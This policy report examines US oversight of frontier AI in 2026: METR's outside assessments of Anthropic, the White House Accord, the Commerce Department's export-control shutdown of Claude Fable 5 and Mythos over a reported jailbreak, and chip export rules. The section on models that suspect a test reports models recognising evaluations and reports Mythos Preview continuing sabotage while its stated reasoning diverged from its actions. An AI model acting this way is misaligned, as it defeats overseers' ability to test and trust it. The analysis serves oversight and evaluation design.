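METR had far more access for its next assessment. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw results for unreleased models, held about 15 interviews, and gave Anthropic a full report of roughly 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of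 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The public can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Readers can examine the trend in benchmark scores, but the redactions cover much of the analysis of what might slow progress. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but said it was not confident in that finding. Outsiders who want to know whether the acceleration will continue therefore have to rely on a judgement that METR itself is unsure of.

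Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. These are decent reasons to keep the evidence from competitors, but they don't apply to a regulator bound to secrecy. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that developers file unredacted versions of their safety reports with a regulator in confidence, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions. Congress could require the same for outside assessments.

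The two autumn assessments are more worrying when read together. The October review appeared 97 days after the 15 July cut-off for the models it covered. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made about six months' worth of progress in that time, which would have weakened the main reason for the low rating before it was published.

Anthropic and its reviewer, METR, also disagreed about an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR could publish this opinion but could not make Anthropic act on it.

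### Models that suspect a test

Every assessor on the list relies on tests, and a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes work in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without breaking a rule. An assessor could normally say with 95% confidence that the true rate of violations is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 960 runs and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 are informative. From those 40, the assessor can conclude only that the rate is below about 7% when the model doesn't suspect a test. To lower that bound to 0.3%, the assessor would need about 25,000 runs in total.

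A model can consider that a situation might be a test without being sure of it, and it may behave the same either way. If it has the same suspicion in 96% of its real work, the tests remain fairly representative. The danger is that the model behaves differently in tests than in use, and no one can tell from the 96% figure alone whether it does.

UK AISI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. That was in April, and later models may be able to tell the difference. Assessors also need to see a model's private reasoning, not just its answers. When Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage begun earlier in a task, UK AISI found that its reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5 to 8% for two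 older Claude models.

A certificate based on tests alone should cover a named version of a model, state how often the model suspected it was being tested, and expire soon. It would be more convincing if the assessor could compare the test results with a sample of the model's real work. Usually only the developer has records of that work, so the certificate would depend on access that the developer controls.

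### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six company leaders: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Greg Brockman (OpenAI). The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It commits each company to four layers of control, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026).

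| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
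| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls operate as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The Accord has no penalties and does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves, and Trump expects them to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they also share an interest in standards that all of them can meet cheaply.

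The wording of the third layer limits what an audit can find. An auditor has to assess whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to stop half of all dangerous requests and the filter stops half, it passes. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether the precautions were adequate.

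The December dates also require each company to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to be in place, so the auditor may start without knowing what to check against. None of the announced dates is for a first audit report, and the published commitments don't require a company to release one.

Still, the Accord changes the debate in Washington. The administration had treated outside evaluators with suspicion, but the Accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A future Congress could adopt the four layers unchanged and add the missing rules on who appoints the auditor and who reads the results.

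### Doubts about the evaluators

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Officials also distrusted the evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) makes the most partisan version of this complaint, adding that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Amodei.

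Critics who want stricter oversight also doubt METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one co-author of the November assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy so that a researcher who receives such an offer would be taken off the project.

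Sacks's charge has some basis. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, and METR has said that it may be missing important evidence. But developers use much the same methods, so rejecting outside assessments on this ground would leave the public with equally uncertain ones from the companies selling the systems. Researchers can also measure how good assessors are with an "auditing game", in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. Redwood Research accepts that such games have often gone well, though it still thinks developers' assessments are less reliable than they are made to appear.

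METR's published verdicts don't clearly support either accusation of bias. METR would hardly have agreed in March and October that the risk was low if it were determined to raise the alarm, nor would it have called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate if it were determined to please the company. A milder bias could still have influenced how METR weighed ambiguous evidence. The best test would be to give the same material to evaluators with different views of AI risk and compare their conclusions, but this is impossible while most of that material is secret.

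Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers, and Amodei has compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them for asking unwelcome questions, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's company policy. METR told Mother Jones that it tries to resist pressure from AI companies by taking no money from them and being open about the terms of its investigations.

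### What credit ratings teach about auditors

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged home loans into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that gave the most favorable. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found that Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Of those it rated triple-A in 2006, 83% later lost that rating.

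The credit rating agencies' fees were only part of the problem. Their models also underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. When prices did fall, thousands of loans failed together. An honest agency using those models would have made many of the same mistakes. AI evaluators run a similar risk if they all rely on tests that AI systems can recognise as tests, however they are paid.

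METR avoids the problem of fees, but a developer that disliked its conclusions could invite a more lenient evaluator next time. The remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law required only a study, and regulators never adopted the idea.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that assigning auditors works. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the pollution as a check. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and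 the factories then polluted less.

Under a similar scheme for AI, the companies would pay into a common fund and CAISI would assign evaluators from an approved list. A second team would repeat a sample of the tests, sometimes on models with a planted flaw. The law would also have to guarantee evaluators access to the models, because an evaluator who depends on a company's invitation is not independent, even if somebody else pays. A model's hidden aims are harder to measure than a factory's emissions, so repeat tests would be better at catching careless or dishonest evaluators than a mistake all the evaluators shared.

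The work requires fewer people than one might expect. METR's November assessment took four researchers 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks. Doing the same twice a year at all six companies that signed the Accord would take 528 person-weeks a year, or about a dozen full-time researchers. That would cover only one question, the speed of AI research, and a full review might need several times as many people. Even then, the salaries would be trivial for the companies. Finding enough qualified people without close ties to any of them would be harder.

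## Who may use a finished model

Until June 2026, American developers decided on their own who could use their models once testing was over. That month, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

### Between secrecy and general release

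A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has several ways to offer a model:

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Few people could misuse it | Nobody else benefits, and accidents can still harm outsiders |
| Trusted partners | Selected organisations | Defenders get a head start on attackers | Somebody has to choose the partners |
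| Identity checks | Anyone who proves who they are | The developer can trace misuse and ban the user | Criminals can steal or buy accounts |
| Tiers of access | Everyone, with stronger models only for better-vetted users | Low-risk uses stay open to all | Disputes about where each tier begins |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone | The widest benefits | Users find ways round the safeguards |

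Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from other people's misuse but not from the developer's own accidents. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Limiting a model to trusted partners reduces the number of possible attackers. If one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious cyberattack, there would be 2,000 attackers among 200 million customers but only five among 500,000 employees of selected companies. The partners can also use the model to repair their own software before attackers get the same help. But a small hospital without access can't prepare this way, and it may be the easiest target once the model, or a rival's, goes on general sale.

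Identity checks let in far more people, but they confirm a name or an employer more easily than an intention. They also make the developer responsible for judging its customers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that companies must then watch users, assess their motives and step in, even though their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

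Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Anyone could use small teaching models anonymously and download their weights. Researchers and businesses could use stronger models, but would have to register and identify themselves to use the most capable of these. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and the operator would log their activity and could cut off their access. An independent body would assess each system's abilities, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicated.

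That rule may be too cautious. A system that works for long periods with authority to act on its own reaches the second-highest level on their five-level scale of autonomy, which pushes it towards the top tier even if its abilities are moderate. Ordinary coding agents already work this way, so read strictly, the rule would bar any programmer without a vetted employer from using them.

Public access depends largely on filters. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of the malicious requests but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. A looser filter would block fewer harmless requests but let more malicious ones through. Attackers also look for jailbreaks, ways of presenting a request that make the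 safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, while a narrow one works only in particular cases.

### From Project Glasswing to the shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software, and gave it to selected organisations instead of the public. Partners in this scheme, Project Glasswing, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They evaluate the model's use in cyber defence, according to MeriTalk.

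The announcement started the process that led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe how it works in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Officials assess models' hacking ability against a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. After that, the developer and the government choose trusted partners to receive the model ahead of the public. The order sets no penalty for refusing, but Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts.

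The order states that it does not establish licensing. The White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying in a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

On 10 June, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party rather than a voluntary review, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

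Two days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell its customers' nationalities, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

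On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had stayed offline until then, returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had agreed to add new filters against cyber misuse. It also promised the government early access to its models and safety measures, information about jailbreaks, and resources for joint research.

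### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, and said the company was working towards a general release as fast as it could. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step. By 8 July, the administration had cleared a broad launch.

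OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether officials chose the customers or only learned their names. Either way, Altman had reason to object. Officials who can delay a general release influence which businesses get the new model first, and those left waiting may be competing with those that already have it. The best argument for involving officials is that security agencies know which banks and utilities are under attack. That is a reason for officials to help choose partners in those industries, but not to help choose which software companies get to write code faster than their rivals.

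The administration finished its review framework by 1 August but chose not to publish it. The Next Web reports that the framework is unclassified, but its benchmarks and threshold for coverage are secret. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models, even though nobody can withdraw them after release. The list of trusted partners is also private, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

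Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed the framework to selected companies, which generally did not include smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for it to be published. No public version appears to have come out by 5 December.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to fail them. But the White House could keep the questions secret and still publish how long a review may take, how officials select partners and how a developer can contest a decision. A small company could then plan a launch without contacts in Washington.

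### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export controls normally apply when a company sends goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately notify a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, but the letter to Anthropic applied to all foreigners worldwide.

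Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Those agencies could plausibly want a model that writes hacking tools, but this hardly explains why a Canadian lawyer should lose access. The second was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

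Four members of the House, including the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, questioned the use of that provision. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

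Even with a valid ground, the department can require an export licence only if there is an export. When somebody in Canada sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed exports" rule, under which a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there has exported it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer direct access to the weights would probably count as a release, but it is much less clear that answering a prompt does.

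Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that access is an export. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The possibility of extracting technology has therefore not been enough to make something a deemed export.

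Older BIS opinions support the same conclusion. Mayer Brown cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it. This is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill merely to settle a doubt.

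The department could answer that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers (distillation), but the exclusion of object code weakens that argument. Rozenshtein raises a better argument, which is that the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign hacker a working attack program, that answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would certainly have released it.

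This argument supports controls on particular answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the whole model and, according to Mayer Brown, did not identify the controlled items it related to. The department could justify banning all foreign use only by showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends partly on how well the filters worked, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

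Anthropic might also have claimed an exemption for software that a company has already widely distributed. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, Anthropic had already given it to hundreds of millions of people. Other federal powers are no better suited to the case. The president can use emergency sanctions law against some cloud services, but that law bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

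Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as the company's lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether answering a prompt is an export, so the department could send a similar letter and keep a model offline while the courts considered the question from the beginning.

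### Two accounts of the jailbreak

An administration official told Axios that another company said it had jailbroken Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused to pause its latest releases (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a similar account but named Fable as the jailbroken model. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

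Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were few, minor and already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before launch, testers from the US and British governments, private firms and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so treating one as grounds for a recall would halt new releases across the industry.

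The government has not published the evidence that would settle the matter. A request to fix flaws can help an attacker, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker may need only to know what the flaw is. But programmers make the same request every day. Anthropic's new filters had trouble distinguishing routine coding and debugging from attacks, so the company had to pass some of this work to an older model, Opus 4.8, while it learned to tell them apart.

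If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, shutting off Fable 5 would have protected very little. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the ability itself was the concern. Singling out Fable would make more sense if officials thought its safeguards were hiding something far more dangerous. The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to new filters, which is consistent with that explanation. Part of the dispute was about how to grade a jailbreak, and Anthropic has since begun working with its Glasswing partners on a common method.

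CEPA, a think tank, objects that the government reviewed Fable 5 before launch, then forced it offline within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. Testers can miss things, so officials should still be able to act on new evidence after a review, but they then have a reason to explain what the review missed.

Restricting access by nationality was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. The department chose that restriction because export law gave it power over foreigners. Everyone lost access to the model only because Anthropic had no way to separate its customers by nationality. A company that could reliably check nationality could have complied and kept selling the same jailbreakable model to Americans.

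### Licensing without a law

Within days of the shutdown, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. The Center for American Progress later called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

Later events largely support this, and a developer that now receives a request can hardly treat it as optional. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models after losing its two best ones for more than two weeks.

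Still, American law requires no licence, and a developer that hears nothing from the government may launch. But the threshold is secret, so a developer that does not know whether its model is covered has good reason to ask first.

The government needs some way to act fast. A jailbreak can spread online in hours, and more attackers might learn it from a public hearing. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and says another administration might have done the same to Mythos. A delay of a few weeks is worth accepting if it prevents a serious attack.

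But the letter to Anthropic had no end date, and it came from an administration already fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting. Judge Lin's later finding of retaliation in that dispute does not prove that the Commerce Department acted from the same motive. Without a published standard or evidence, however, outsiders cannot tell an honest emergency order from a vindictive one.

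The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would improve on this mainly by requiring officials to identify an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could still have kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days before a judge looked at the case.

Another bill would make the review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA, which would have 30 days to review them and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it without them if the government missed its deadline.

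Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. That is a good argument when the testing involves classified work on weapons. Amodei's plan, which starts with a third party's test, would make it harder for officials to treat two similar models differently without explaining why. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting cleared outside testers examine the model and requiring the NSA to respond to their findings.

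Emergency powers have drawbacks even when officials use them honestly. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own products, citing satellites, night-vision equipment and encryption as examples. A foreign bank that lost Fable 5 overnight might reasonably want a second model that Washington cannot switch off. But Reinsch also thinks that weak controls let dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and he sees neither approach as clearly better.

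### Withholding a discovery

By December 2026 the government and the developers were arguing about access to a discovery rather than a model. AI companies had told officials about weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secure. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cyber offices said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that officials and the companies repeated the assessment at a White House meeting the next day.

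The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

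A discovery made with a model is harder to control than the model itself. A developer can let customers use a model without giving them the weights, and can cut off their access later. But anyone who has read how an attack works can remember it and pass it on. Other people may also find the same weakness with their own models. If five other groups each had an independent 10% chance of finding it in any three months, the chance that at least one would find it would be 41% within three months and 88% within a year.

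Secrecy is therefore useful mainly because it gives people time to make repairs. Software companies often keep a flaw quiet for a few weeks or months while they prepare a fix. Replacing a cryptographic method can take years, because banks, phone makers and governments all have to change their systems. The three agencies want to speed this up, and they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to gain the same AI capabilities. But the engineers doing the work need to know what to replace, and each person who learns the details could leak them.

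The NSA also has mixed interests, since it protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A weakness that endangers the public may be useful to the agency, so it should not decide alone how long to keep such a weakness secret. The companies could agree with outside cryptographers on a publication date and postpone it only if essential repairs were unfinished. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

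So far the companies have restricted their findings voluntarily. A government ban on publication would be hard to defend under the First Amendment, because the government itself has said that the discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat.

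## Who can obtain the chips and weights

A law on AI models affects only those who have a model or can get the chips to train one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control. The United States is home to the leading chip designers, so it can influence who trains models even in countries where its laws on models have no force. It has much less influence over who gets the weights of a model that someone else has already trained.

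### Thirty thousand chips for 96 days

If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American laws, takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 30,000 chips running for about 96 days. Export controls change how many chips a developer has and how fast they are.

| Chips available | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
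|---|---|
| 30,000 advanced chips, bought or rented | 96 days |
| 30,000 chips a third as fast | 290 days |
| The slower chips plus 5,000 smuggled advanced ones | 190 days |
| 750 advanced chips | Over 10 years |

A ban on sales moves a developer from the first row to the second, if it can get slower chips at home. But if it can rent 30,000 advanced chips in another country, the run takes 96 days again, unless rental is banned too. The last row shows roughly how much computing power a Chinese company may still rent at one foreign data centre without an American licence. Smuggling shortens the run again, though by less than the table suggests, because fast and slow chips don't work together perfectly.

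Better training methods weaken all these controls. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The 30,000 slower chips could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in only 58 days. Belfield concedes that control through chips would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a shortage can hurt them even after they have trained a good model.

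### American chip policy since 2025

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), 18 allies could import advanced chips without limit, while officials would normally refuse exports to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country had a default allocation equivalent to about 49,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A country could get up to twice that allocation by making security commitments to the US government. The rule also controlled exports of closed models' weights.

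The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. The repeal also removed the control on weights.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the U.S. government. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export office, BIS, switched from refusing applications for the H200 and similar chips by default to reviewing them case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

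The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records in November 2026. Chinese companies had sought 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved about 879,000 by May, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent had approval for 150,000, enough to complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in under three weeks. The Pentagon lists Tencent and three other buyers as linked to China's military, and together the four account for more than 30% of the approved chips.

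None of the approved chips had shipped as of May. In July Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The licences have therefore added little to Chinese computing power so far. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have been enough for 29 clusters of 30,000 chips each.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies were renting computing time on advanced chips abroad. A 2023 rule barred exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly cover the sale of computing time on them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there served Chinese customers.

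A new rule on this remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company from China or another listed country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies across data centres that share work, so a developer cannot lawfully avoid it by dividing one training run among several linked sites. The developer could still rent 750 chips from each of several unconnected operators to run separate experiments.

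The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. A data centre needs permission to start serving such a customer above the limit, and one that already does so has 90 days to get permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip seller knows of a violation.

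BIS may lack the power to enforce all of this, because its older opinions did not treat cloud computing as an export. BIS supported the bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). This rule still has a firmer basis than the order that shut off Anthropic's Fable 5, because the chips crossed a border.

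Smuggling is harder to measure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded only that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China when he testified under oath on 1 December. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

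The Megaspeed affair gave Congress a reason to tighten the rules itself. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described the sales ban as permanent. The Match Act would press allies to restrict the machines that China needs to make its own chips. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or another way to detect diversion.

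### Chips that need a licence to run

One way to locate a chip is to send it a coded message from a computer whose location is known, then time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from that computer. The American chip industry has called such mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has nevertheless announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to install software that can track its processors.

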